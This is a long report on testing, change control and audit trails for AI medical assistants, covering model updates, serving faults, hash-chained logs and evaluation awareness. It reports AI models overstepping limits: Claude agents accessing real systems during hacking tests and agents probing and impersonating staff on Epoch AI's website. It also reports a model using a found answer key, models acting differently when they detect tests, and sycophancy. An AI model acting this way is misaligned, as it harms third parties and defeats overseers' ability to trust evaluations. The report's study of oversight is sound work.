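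A company that makes software for patients might well want a warmer assistant. Its engineers could reasonably write in the impact assessment that the change affects style and not doses, then rerun a few standard benchmarks and find nothing wrong.

Jan Betley and colleagues reported a more extreme result in 2025, published in *Nature* in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. On a set of selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. In a control experiment, the training examples contained the same kind of code, but the user had asked for insecure code for a computer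 security class. The model trained on those examples did not become hostile. An engineer who looked only at the code in the training data could not have told the two cases apart.

Both teams chose their training data to investigate such effects, so their results don't measure how often an ordinary update goes wrong. Most updates may be harmless, but the maker can't tell which ones by looking at the change, so it can't use an impact assessment to decide which safety tests to skip. It has to run every safety test after any change to the weights.

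Changing the instructions can have similar effects. In April 2026 Anthropic added a length limit to the instructions of Claude Code, its programming tool, much like the limit in the invented change record. It asked the model to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final reply, unless the task needed more detail. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing showed no decline, and the company released the change on 16 April. Users were already complaining about other problems, and while investigating, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the instructions to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models, and the company withdrew the limit on 20 April.

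A small drop in a model's score is easy to miss. Suppose a new instruction lowers the score from 90% to 87%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 95% confidence level, a tester needs about 1,800 questions for each version, if each version gets different questions. A test with 100 questions would usually miss the drop.

Anthropic found that the limit caused the damage in combination with other changes to the instructions, which complicates the search for a cause. With ten changed lines, a tester can remove one line at a time in ten runs, but trying every combination would take 1,024 runs. To decide whether a release is safe, the maker only needs to test the exact combination it plans to release. If that test fails, it can then look for the cause.

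The maker of the medicines assistant can still avoid some retesting, because impact assessments remain reliable for parts that are ordinary software, such as the drug database and the program that holds back doses. If the maker corrects the dose range for one medicine, it can check which replies use that entry and test only those. This is another reason to put the important risk controls outside the model, where the maker can tell what a change affects.

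### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model sycophantic, or overly agreeable. The model flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually candid account of how this got through testing.

OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably made this worse, since people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them.

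OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway, completing the rollout on 25 April. Late on 27 April, it edited the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

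A traceability matrix would have exposed the gap before the release. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour explicitly discouraged it. A device file would list these as a hazard and a requirement. But none of OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy, so the matrix cell for the corresponding test would have been empty. A reviewer could have noticed this without knowing how the new reward worked.

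OpenAI needed a sycophancy test, and the previous version's results on it, to find out how bad the problem was, because the matrix would not have shown this. In the change record, OpenAI should also have listed the new reward and the behaviours it might encourage. At the approval step, it should have recorded the testers' doubts alongside the favourable scores. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it should have paid closer attention to those doubts. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and to treat problems with general behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.

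A sycophantic medicines assistant could lead patients to take an unsafe dose. A patient who writes "my kidneys are basically fine now, so I can take the normal dose, right?" wants to hear yes. If the model encourages the patient, they might answer no when the program that holds back doses asks about kidney disease. If the assistant had been built on GPT-4o that weekend, the assistant's maker would have received no useful warning. OpenAI admits that it did not announce the update proactively, because it expected the effects to be subtle, and that its release notes did not include enough detail about what had changed.

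The GPT-4o case also shows a weakness in rules that tie new safety tests to a model's abilities. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy called for a full new assessment when a model had become much more capable, measured by a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Such a rule makes sense for dangers that depend on what a model can do, like help with biological weapons. But the GPT-4o update mainly changed how the model treated people, so a rule based on ability probably would not have required new tests.

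### Anthropic's serving faults of August 2025

Anthropic's models got worse in August 2025, even though nobody had intended to change them, because three faults in the systems that run Claude overlapped for several weeks. Two were the misdirected requests and the stray foreign characters already described. The third was a hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip, and it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

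The misdirected requests show how a fault can grow unnoticed. In *Model output quality* (2025), an incident log for customers, Anthropic dates the fault from 5 August to 4 September, says it got worse from 29 August, and describes the share of Claude Sonnet 4 requests affected as "a small percentage". The share reached 16% in the worst hour, and a customer whose patients asked questions during that hour would want to know the higher figure.

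The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic's internal checks missed the problems at first and that user complaints led the company to them. The complaints were confusing because Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of hardware, and each fault produced different symptoms on different machines.

A record of which server answered each test question would have made the routing fault much easier to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 90% of questions correctly on normal servers and 70% on the wrong ones. If 1% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall score falls to 89.8%, a drop nobody would notice. Even if 16% do, the score falls only to 86.8%. But a tester who groups the results by server would find a gap of 20 percentage points, and 100 questions on each type of server would usually be enough to detect it.

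Some misconfigured servers produced the foreign characters, affecting requests from 25 August onward. If Anthropic had put server settings under the same change control as the model, an investigator could have compared the date when the bad answers began with the list of recent changes. A change log is less useful for the compiler bug, which could go unnoticed for a long time before anything triggered it. To find a bug like that, a developer has to send the same questions to every hardware platform, compare the answers, and repeat the test whenever it changes the serving software.

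Device makers would find this familiar, because ordinary device software can also fail after someone replaces a compiler or a server. But the failure is harder to notice in a language model, which usually keeps writing fluent answers that are wrong a little more often, while a faulty insulin calculator might crash or give an obviously impossible number.

### When the supplier makes the change

The maker of the medicines assistant can't record a change it doesn't know about. The FDA distinguishes changes by their source in its August 2026 discussion paper. Arnold & Porter lists the sources as the maker's own updates and retraining, the model's continuing evolution, and updates by the foundation model's developer.

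Current US quality rules deal best with the maker's own updates. Lenz explains that a design change after release triggers verification, but a generative AI device may change continuously, or its performance may drift without any identifiable change. She suggests the rules may need updating. In a case like Anthropic's, the maker would have made no design change of its own to trigger a test.

The FDA has asked which changes a maker may simply document in its own quality system and which should need the agency's authorisation first. It has also asked how makers should detect and evaluate changes to a supplier's model. Covington mentions contractual arrangements and technical controls as possible answers to the second question.

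To answer the first question, it would be better to ask which part changed and whether the maker has repeated the full set of safety tests than to ask how large the change was, because a single line of instructions can do measurable damage. If the maker corrects an entry in the drug database, it could note this only in its own records. A new foundation model affects every answer the assistant gives, so the regulator has much more reason to review the test results before patients use the updated assistant.

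A maker could try to include new versions of the foundation model in its predetermined change control plan. The protocol would be easy to write. It would require the maker to repeat every safety test with new questions and to keep the old version if the new one failed any test. The description of modifications would be much harder to write, because the maker can't say what will be different about a model that its supplier hasn't built yet. The FDA would therefore have to authorise the tests without knowing what would be tested. It might accept such a plan for the form-filling version of the assistant, where a fixed table supplies the doses and the model only has to enter facts correctly. It would have less reason to accept one for a model that writes the advice itself.

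According to Innolitics, a maker could also test a modified device on the same capabilities as before, with its original scores as the baseline. This would detect a decline in anything the maker had measured, but not a new hazard. Suppose the supplier's next model can read photographs, and patients start sending pictures of their pill bottles. None of the old tests includes a photograph, so the new model could pass all of them and still misread a 5 mg label as 50 mg. The maker therefore has to review its list of hazards before it repeats the tests.

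This is easier if the contract requires notice of changes, because the maker can then run the old and new versions on the same questions before any patient uses the new one. But suppliers eventually retire old versions, sometimes with only a few months' notice, and the maker then has to switch or withdraw its product. To support its claim again, it needs about 3,000 new kidney cases, which is a lot of work for a small company in a few months. A sensible maker would write extra cases in advance and keep them unused until it needs them.

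### Retesting every night

Contracts don't help with changes that the supplier doesn't announce or doesn't know about. To detect these, the maker can repeat a smaller test every night, as Innolitics suggested to the FDA. How well this works depends on how many questions the test has and how many failures trigger an alarm.

Suppose the medicines assistant is tested with 300 new questions from kidney patients each night, and its true rate of unsafe doses is 0.1%. The chance of at least one unsafe dose in a night is:

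1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 26%

Now suppose an unannounced update raises the rate to 0.5%. The chance becomes:

1 − 0.995^300 ≈ 78%

A single failure is therefore weak evidence of a change. If the maker investigates every failure, it will do so about one night in four even when nothing has changed. If it waits for more failures, it gets fewer false alarms but takes longer to notice a real problem.

| Failures in one night needed for an alarm | False alarms in 30 nights if nothing has changed | Chance of an alarm on a given night at 0.5% | Chance of an alarm within a week at 0.5% |
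|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | About 8 | 78% | Over 99% |
| 2 or more | About 1 | 44% | 98% |
| 3 or more | About 1 in 9 months | 19% | 77% |

Requiring two failures looks like a reasonable compromise. The maker could also add up each week's results, which would cover 2,100 questions. It would expect about 2 failures at the old rate and 10 or 11 at the new one. An alarm set at six or more failures would detect the change about 95% of the time and give a false alarm about once a year.

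Waiting a week, however, would expose more patients to unsafe doses. If 1,000 kidney patients ask about a dose each day, the higher rate means about 5 unsafe doses a day instead of 1, or about 28 more in a week. The maker could instead treat two failures in a night as a first alarm and immediately run 3,000 new questions. It would expect about 3 failures at the old rate and about 15 at the new one. If it treats 8 or more failures as confirmation, the chance of a false alarm at the old rate is less than 2%, as is the chance of missing the increase at the new rate.

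Pharmacists have to write each new question and work out the safe dose, so using new questions every night is expensive. Repeating the same 300 questions is much cheaper and makes a change on those questions easier to notice. But it can't reveal a change that affects only patients unlike those in the questions, and the supplier receives the same questions every night. The maker could use a fixed set on most nights and add some new cases each week.

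The time of day matters too. A program that sends all 300 questions at 3 a.m. might never reach the servers that cause trouble at midday. Sending one question about every five minutes spreads the same number of questions over the whole day, including the busiest hours.

The maker also has to decide in advance what it will do when the larger test confirms a change. If the supplier still offers the old version, the maker can switch back to it, but a fault in the servers may affect both versions. The safest fallback is for the assistant to stop giving doses and refer patients to a pharmacist until the maker has found the cause. The FDA could require this rule in the original authorisation, so that nobody has to argue about it while patients are receiving unsafe doses.

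## Audit trails: who did what, and whether the record was altered

The medicines assistant's nightly test produces more than 100,000 results a year. An employee could hide a bad week by deleting a few failures from the database, and someone checking it a year later would see only a good week. Companies in regulated industries guard against this with an audit trail, a time-stamped record of who did what, kept so that others can detect alterations.

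### What drug and device rules ask of electronic records

The US rules on electronic records (21 CFR Part 11, or "Part 11") date from 1997. They apply when a drug or device maker uses a computer to keep a record that another FDA rule requires.

Suppose an engineer at the assistant's maker changes the recorded pass mark for the kidney test from zero unsafe doses to two. Under Part 11, the computer must automatically record the date and time of the change, and the old value must stay readable. Only authorised people may use the system, and each electronic signature must belong to one person. If the engineer signs the change, the record must show the engineer's name, the time of signing, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. The maker must keep the audit trail at least as long as the record it describes, and must be able to give FDA inspectors complete copies in both readable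 and electronic form.

In 2003 guidance, the FDA said it would use discretion in enforcing Part 11's specific requirements for audit trails, retention and copies, while still enforcing the other rules that require the records. Part 11 doesn't prescribe a technology, so a maker can use an ordinary database, where an administrator with enough access might be able to edit both the record and its audit trail. FDA warning letters to drug makers have described laboratories where staff shared passwords or switched the audit trail off.

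The agency's 2018 guidance on data integrity for drug makers recommends that whoever reviews a record also reviews the trail of changes to it. It prohibits "testing into compliance", which means testing sample after sample until one passes. An AI developer could do the same by repeating a safety test until the model passes.

If the medicines assistant is a medical device, Part 11 covers its maker's records but not those of the foundation model's supplier, because no FDA rule requires the supplier to keep records about the model.

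### The design history file under the 2026 rules

Medical device makers used to keep the records of a product's design in a "design history file". The US quality rules dropped the term in February 2026, but the duty continues under clause 7.3.10 of ISO 13485, which requires a "design and development file" for each type or family of device. The file must contain or point to records showing that the design met its requirements and records of design changes. A maker can keep using its old file and the old name if the contents meet the standard.

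For each design review, ISO 13485 requires a record of which design the reviewers considered, who took part, when, what they concluded and what had to happen next. Any later change to a record must remain identifiable. The maker must keep records for the device's lifetime, as the maker defines it, and for at least two years after release, so a company that replaces its assistant every few months can't discard a version's test records when it retires that version. The 2026 rules also ended an exemption that let makers withhold internal audit reports from FDA inspectors.

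### A proposed audit trail for language models

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, designed an equivalent for companies that build or adapt language models. In their example, an imaginary hospital uses an AI assistant to draft notes after each visit. Months after the launch, staff notice that patients with abnormal test results have waited too long for follow-up. To find out whether the assistant contributed, the hospital needs to know which version was running, which instructions it had, when those changed, and how often doctors accepted its drafts with few edits. In many organisations this information is scattered across settings files, ticket systems and emails.

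The proposed log would collect records of who did what in one place. Small programs called emitters would send an entry whenever something happens, and people would add their own decisions through a form.

| Stage | What the log records | Who or what records it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Start and end of training, versions of the data and code, fingerprints of saved models | Training software |
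| Evaluation | Results, questions used, known limitations | Test software |
| Approval | Who allowed what, why and under which conditions | The person who decided |
| Deployment | Version in use, instructions, settings, which users have it, any return to an older version | Release software |
| Monitoring | Details of requests and replies, filters triggered, signs of declining performance, incidents and their resolution | Software that serves the model, and staff |

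People can record three kinds of decision. An approval lets a step go ahead. A waiver permits a departure from a usual control, for a limited time or under stated conditions. In an attestation, someone vouches for a statement, such as that an evaluation is complete.

Every log entry has the same basic fields, including the time, the person or program responsible, and codes for the model, dataset and deployment. If a patient takes an overdose on 3 May on the medicines assistant's advice, an auditor can select the entries for that deployment, sort them by time, and see which version and instructions were active that day and who had approved them. A regulator could also use software to check every log for patterns such as a release with no earlier approval.

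Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small open-source program to demonstrate the idea, and connecting it to a popular training tool takes only a few lines of code. Nobody has yet tested the design in a real investigation, and the team calls for studies of how auditors would use it. They also caution that a log shows the order of events but not their causes. If complaints begin the day after someone changes the instructions, the change is a likely cause, but an investigator would need to test both versions of the instructions to find out.

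The demonstration program records the start and end of training separately, but it records an evaluation in a single entry with its results. A tester who sees many failures and stops the run halfway may therefore leave no entry. The maker could fix this by logging the start of each test before sending the first question.

### A chain of four entries

The proposal uses a hash chain to make alterations detectable. Each entry contains the previous entry's fingerprint, and its own fingerprint depends on that one.

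A real log would use SHA-256, but a much simpler fingerprint lets readers follow the calculation by hand. To get each fingerprint, we add the number in the entry to the previous fingerprint, multiply the sum by 37, and keep the last three digits. The first entry has no previous fingerprint, so it uses an agreed starting value, here 123.

| Entry | Number in the entry | Previous fingerprint | Its own fingerprint |
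|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A pharmacist sets the pass mark at 0 unsafe doses | 0 | 123 | 551 |
| 2. The first run ends with 4 unsafe doses | 4 | 551 | 535 |
| 3. An engineer changes 1 line of the instructions | 1 | 535 | 832 |
| 4. The second run ends with 0 unsafe doses | 0 | 832 | 784 |

For entry two, the sum is (551 + 4) × 37 = 20,535, so the fingerprint is 535.

If someone edits entry two so that the first run also has 0 unsafe doses, an auditor who repeats the calculation gets 551 × 37 = 20,387 and a fingerprint of 387, but the log still has 535. The editor could replace 535 with 387, but entry three would still list 535 as the previous fingerprint. Correcting entry three changes its fingerprint from 832 to 356, which no longer matches entry four, so each repair moves the mismatch to the next entry.

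This simple fingerprint is too weak for real use because some edits, such as changing the 4 to 1,004, would leave it at 535. SHA-256 does not have this weakness, and it covers the whole entry, including names and times.

### What the chain misses

An editor who controls the whole log can recalculate every remaining fingerprint. Entry four then gets the fingerprint 172, and the chain is consistent again. A laptop can rebuild a chain of a million entries in seconds, so a chain that never leaves the company offers little protection against tampering by the company.

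The remedy is to send a fingerprint of the record to an outside party. If the maker had sent the fingerprint 784 to the regulator on the evening of the second run, the rebuilt chain ending in 172 would not match it. The maker has to do this often, because it can still rewrite anything added since it last sent a fingerprint. Ojewale and colleagues suggest using outside time-stamping services or a shared log run by a neutral party.

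Even with time stamps, a dishonest maker could keep a separate chain for each of five attempts at the test, have the last fingerprint of each chain time-stamped, and later produce only the chain with the best result. To prevent this, the recipient of the fingerprint has to know which product it belongs to and accept only one chain for that product, which a regulator could do but an anonymous time-stamping service could not.

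Lodging fingerprints also makes it possible to detect deletions from the end of the log. A simple chain can't show by itself that nobody has cut it short, although Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms this. If someone deletes entry four, the first three still match. A regulator who holds entry four's fingerprint, 784, would notice that no remaining entry produces it.

A chain can't reveal a test that nobody logged. An engineer can run the kidney questions from a laptop that has no emitter, see the answers, and log only the next run. The foundation model supplier's bills might expose the unlogged run, and the maker can make such runs harder by keeping the questions on a server that logs every use. Accidental gaps are also common. Solozobov quotes a study by Nian and colleagues, who found that the logs of AI agents often omit errors, retries, approvals and handovers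 between agents.

A chain also can't show whether an entry was true when it was made. If a pharmacist logs that they checked 200 replies but checked only 20, the fingerprints will still match. An auditor has to look for entries that don't fit together, such as 200 replies checked in four minutes. Recording entries automatically makes this kind of false entry less common, but a computer's clock can be wrong, and an automatic grader can mark an overdose as safe.

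### Why decisions need records too

Even a perfect log of test runs would not show why the company considered the results good enough. Martino Lena argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that safety claims rest on judgments about what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing. Companies make these judgments themselves and often present them in their reports as technical details.

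One of her examples comes from OpenAI's report on its model GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI tests for dangerous abilities, it counts a refusal to answer as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and refuses 30. It scores 70% under this rule, 40% if refusals count as failures, and 57% if the tester leaves them out. OpenAI's rule is the cautious one for a dangerous skill, because it risks overstating the danger rather than missing it. But all three scores fit the same 100 replies, so no one can tell from the test log who chose the rule, or whether they had already seen the scores.

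According to the same report, OpenAI had found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI released the model anyway and said it would not accept any further loss in its ability to monitor that reasoning. More testing could measure the loss more exactly, but someone still had to decide how much was acceptable.

For the kidney test, the decision records would have to answer at least these questions:

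- **Who set the pass mark?** A pharmacist chose zero unsafe doses a week before the first run, because one overdose can kill.
- **Who saw the result before the release?** The pharmacist, the lead engineer and the head of product saw it on 4 June.
- **Who overruled whom?** The pharmacist wanted 3,000 new cases instead of rewordings of 300. The head of product released the assistant without them, because a competitor was about to launch.
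- **Why did testing stop?** The plan called for 3,000 conversations, and the maker had completed them.

A maker can eventually get a passing result by restarting the count after every failure. Suppose the true rate of unsafe doses is exactly 1 in 1,000, and the maker keeps restarting until it has 3,000 safe answers in a row. This will take about 19,000 independent questions on average. The final 3,000 answers would look exactly like a planned test with no failures, which a product with this rate would pass only 5% of the time.

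ISO 13485 requires medical device makers to keep part of this record, including who took part in a design review and what they concluded, but it does not explicitly require them to record who disagreed. STREAM, the reporting standard for AI safety tests involving chemical and biological weapons, covers disagreements.

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, publish a list of the steps at which developers have to make such judgments. Developers would have to explain what they decided at each step, but could still decide as they liked. The office could then compare companies and ask why one always makes the more lenient choice.

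A company that has to log reasons for its decisions might use stock phrases or invent the reasons afterwards. Stock phrases are hard to prevent, although a regulator would soon notice the same paragraph under every decision. Reasons invented afterwards are easier to deal with. If the company has to log its reason for the pass mark and lodge a fingerprint of that entry before the first test run, it can't adapt the reason to the score.

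### Anthropic's unread transcripts

Logs are useful only if someone reads them, and Anthropic had hundreds of millions of transcripts. In the summer of 2026, it scanned about 141,000 of them, from tests of its models' hacking skills, for signs that a model had reached the real internet. It found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and disclosed them on 30 July. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

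Anthropic reported in September that it had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts for that scan, and that the agent had missed a set of them. Staff came across the set in August while assembling files for METR, an independent evaluator. It contained a fourth incident, from January, which nobody had noticed for about seven months.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A program first flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents but no others as severe. At five minutes per transcript, a person would need about 20,000 working years to read all 481 million. Companies with this many transcripts therefore have to use software to review most of them, and a regulator needs to know how well that review works.

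Anthropic ran its newer monitors on the known incidents and found that those that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the most serious one. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led these monitors to classify the incident as causing no real harm.

People at Anthropic made a similar mistake in July, when the company explained that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew this explanation as too strong a claim to base only on what the models had written. The log recorded the models' reasoning accurately, but that reasoning was not a reliable account of why they acted. To learn more, researchers restarted a model from points within the original transcript, changed the evidence it saw, and watched whether its actions changed. They could do this only because the transcripts were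 detailed enough to restart from, unlike any of the records that Solozobov examined.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers less serious behaviour. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, worked around restrictions on data, and took other unintended actions, in some cases on sites run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and notified each agency.

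A company can catch unintended actions sooner by monitoring a model as it acts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that detects when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The useful record for a regulator would be the list of alerts, with the time of each, who responded and how long they took.

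### The Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI reports

In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI models, gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. According to Neely's *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (2026), the agents searched the live website of Epoch AI for answers, probed it for weaknesses and posed as Epoch staff. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they returned to the real one twice. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) counts three events and states that the agents accessed no private data.

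According to Neely, Trajectory acknowledged in its own report a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. A procedure that relies on one person reading the log fails when that person is ill, so it should name a deputy. Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging who inspects the evidence and when. A program could use those entries to send a warning when nobody has opened the log for a day.

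Both organisations published their reports in November, although no regulator required it. Neely argues that knowing the other side would publish disciplined each of them. Epoch did not have to rely on Trajectory's log, because the agents had visited Epoch's own website. Neely concedes that two reports are weak evidence and that both organisations had their reputations to consider. The mechanism also works only if the affected party notices. A patient who gets a dangerous dose from the medicines assistant has no server log and may never learn that the dose was wrong.

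Epoch proposed three minimum standards for companies that run such tests: informed consent beforehand, active monitoring during the test and full reporting afterwards.

### How long developers have to keep records

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, but developers can hand over only what they have kept. The EU's code of practice for these models sets the retention periods. Developers sign the code voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the law.

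| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Earlier versions of the model's documentation | 10 years after the model goes on the market |
| For the most capable models: descriptions of the design, evaluations and safeguards | 10 years after the model goes on the market |
| For the most capable models: key decisions in assessing and reducing risks | 10 years |
| For the most capable models: information about serious incidents | 5 years |

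These periods are much longer than the two-year minimum for devices. The third row covers many of the decisions that Martino Lena wants to see, but she objects that the code still lets developers decide what is relevant and how to describe it.

The code has two other weaknesses. It calls for developers to protect documentation from "unintended alterations", which covers accidents but not a deliberate edit by the developer. It also requires a detailed description of each evaluation rather than the full set of transcripts. A developer's report to the AI Office must include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, but five conversations out of 3,000 would probably miss a rare failure.

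Separate rules in the EU's AI Act require automatic logs for AI systems in high-risk uses, and the systems' providers must keep those logs for at least six months. Six months can be too short. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, the record of the January incident would have been gone before anyone discovered the incident in August.

### Cost, privacy and trade secrecy

Companies object that complete logs would cost too much, but storage is a small part of the cost. If the medicines assistant had 100,000 conversations a day, at 10 kilobytes each, ten years of them would fit on a single 4-terabyte hard drive. Reading the logs costs far more, and Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that a busy system can generate millions of records. A company can keep everything but have people examine only the decisions, failures and alerts, and use software to search the rest. Ojewale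 and colleagues expect the cost of connecting the log to existing software to be modest, but they published no measurements from a large company.

The privacy objection is stronger, because questions about medicines reveal people's illnesses. Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging mainly times, versions and fingerprints, and keeping full conversations in a separate store that few people can open. But a short answer is easy to work out from its fingerprint. Anyone can calculate the fingerprints of "yes" and "no" and see which one matches a patient's answer about kidney disease. Adding a long random number to the answer before taking the fingerprint prevents this.

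The separate store also lets the maker delete a patient's conversation on request. The chain stays intact because it contains only the conversation's fingerprint, but nobody can check the conversation after it is deleted, so the log should record who deleted it and why. This doesn't affect the kidney test itself, because its patients are simulated.

Employees also have a privacy interest. Ojewale and colleagues warn that companies must not use the logs as an excuse to watch their staff. The log should name people for the decisions they sign, but it should not have to track how they spend their day. Named records might also make people less candid, since a written doubt could turn up in a lawsuit. The maker can counter this by requiring each reviewer to sign either an objection or a statement that they have none, so that anyone with a serious doubt has to write it down or sign something untrue.

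Trade secrecy is the easiest objection to answer, because a company can prove that a record exists without revealing it. In the proposal, a company shares a signed reference to an entry in its private log and only a few harmless details, such as the model's version and the fingerprints of the files. The foundation model's supplier could issue such a reference on the day it updates the model, including the fingerprint of its internal test results. The assistant's maker could add the reference to its own log without seeing the results. If a regulator later obtained the results in confidence, it could check that they had not been changed since the day of the update.

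## Whether test results hold in real use

Device testing assumes that a product behaves the same whether or not someone is testing it. This is a safe assumption for a blood glucose meter, which cannot detect a test. When a product can detect one, passing may be very weak evidence of how it behaves in real use. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests from cues such as the position of the steering wheel. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road.

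Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests, but a language model can pick up a similar ability from its training. Anything in the tester's messages can serve as a clue, and a neat case description with every relevant fact in one paragraph does not look much like a message from a worried patient.

Test results can also fail to carry over because people use a product in ways its tests leave out. The invented medicines assistant, for example, could pass verification by asking about "renal impairment" and fail validation with patients who don't know the phrase. Bean and colleagues measured a gap of this kind in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomised study of 1,298 people in Britain. When the language models were given written medical scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People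 who used the same models to work through the scenarios named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who didn't use the models.

Trials with real users can reveal some gaps between test results and real use. Gaps that arise when a model detects it is being tested are harder to deal with, because the model may also detect the trials and behave differently in them.

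### Telling a test from real use

The early evidence was anecdotal. In 2024 Anthropic hid a sentence about pizza toppings in a long set of documents to see whether Claude 3 Opus could find it. The model found it and speculated that someone had inserted it "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

In *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The best model scored 0.83 overall, and the best score on agent tasks was 0.95.

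Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *EvalDetectBench* with 12 newer models, 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. They picked up to five questions that worked best for each model from a pool of 20, which included whether anyone would come to harm if the answer were subtly wrong. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three closed model families scored highest in its family.

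Scores for how well a model recognises tests depend partly on which models appear in the transcripts, a detail that a summary could easily leave out. Every model used as a judge tended to rate coding sessions with Claude models as more like real use. The identity of the model in the transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings, enough to change which models ranked highest. A developer who reports these scores should therefore state where the "real" transcripts came from.

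Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen et al., 2025) found that a probe could separate tests from real use, and that models may easily identify existing deception tests as artificial. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports AUROC above 0.7 for probes on all six models it examined. A probe's success shows that the information is present inside the model, but not that the model uses it. The probe might also be responding to something that often accompanies tests, such as tidy formatting.

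Asking a model directly has the opposite weakness, because a model that can answer a question when asked may never consider it otherwise. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper limit. They also assume that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

### Mentioning the test

Some models bring up being tested without being asked. Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed such remarks rising from 20% to 80% of cases over the course of training. The figure for Claude Opus 4.7 was about 9% in one alignment evaluation in April 2026. These percentages come from different tests, so they don't show whether the behavior is becoming more or less common.

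A regulator with the transcripts can count how often a model remarks that it is being tested, but a low count is weak reassurance. Apollo found that models that do not write out their reasoning made such remarks less than 1% of the time, but did not obviously behave as though they were unaware of the test. Anthropic has used a method called natural language autoencoders to look for signs of test recognition in a model's internal activity. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method found such signs on about 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and on 16% of a test for destructive coding, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

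Training can also stop a model from saying that it recognizes a test, even if it still does. A developer who rewards a model for not mentioning tests will count fewer such remarks, but the model may become harder to assess.

### Behaving differently

When a model recognises a test or mentions it, the result is wrong only if the model then behaves differently. The best public evidence that this happens comes from work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in September 2025. They trained two models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for one of the models, o3. But the trained models also reasoned more about being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers suppressed that reasoning and rarer when they introduced it. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model does not think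 it is being tested.

A model can also score higher because it recognizes a test. In March 2026 Anthropic described how Claude Opus 4.6 had noticed that some very specific web-research questions looked like a benchmark. The model guessed which one, found the answer key and used it. On a test for a dangerous ability, a model might instead deliberately underperform and appear less capable than it is. A model might also act more recklessly in a test than in real use because it expects no real consequences.

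The medicines assistant's test results depend on how often it recognises a test and how its behaviour then changes. Suppose it recognises 80% of tests but also mistakes 10% of real conversations for tests, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.85, within the range that Li and colleagues found. Suppose also that it responds more cautiously whenever it classifies a conversation as a test, and then never gives kidney patients an unsafe dose, but otherwise does so 4 times in 1,000.

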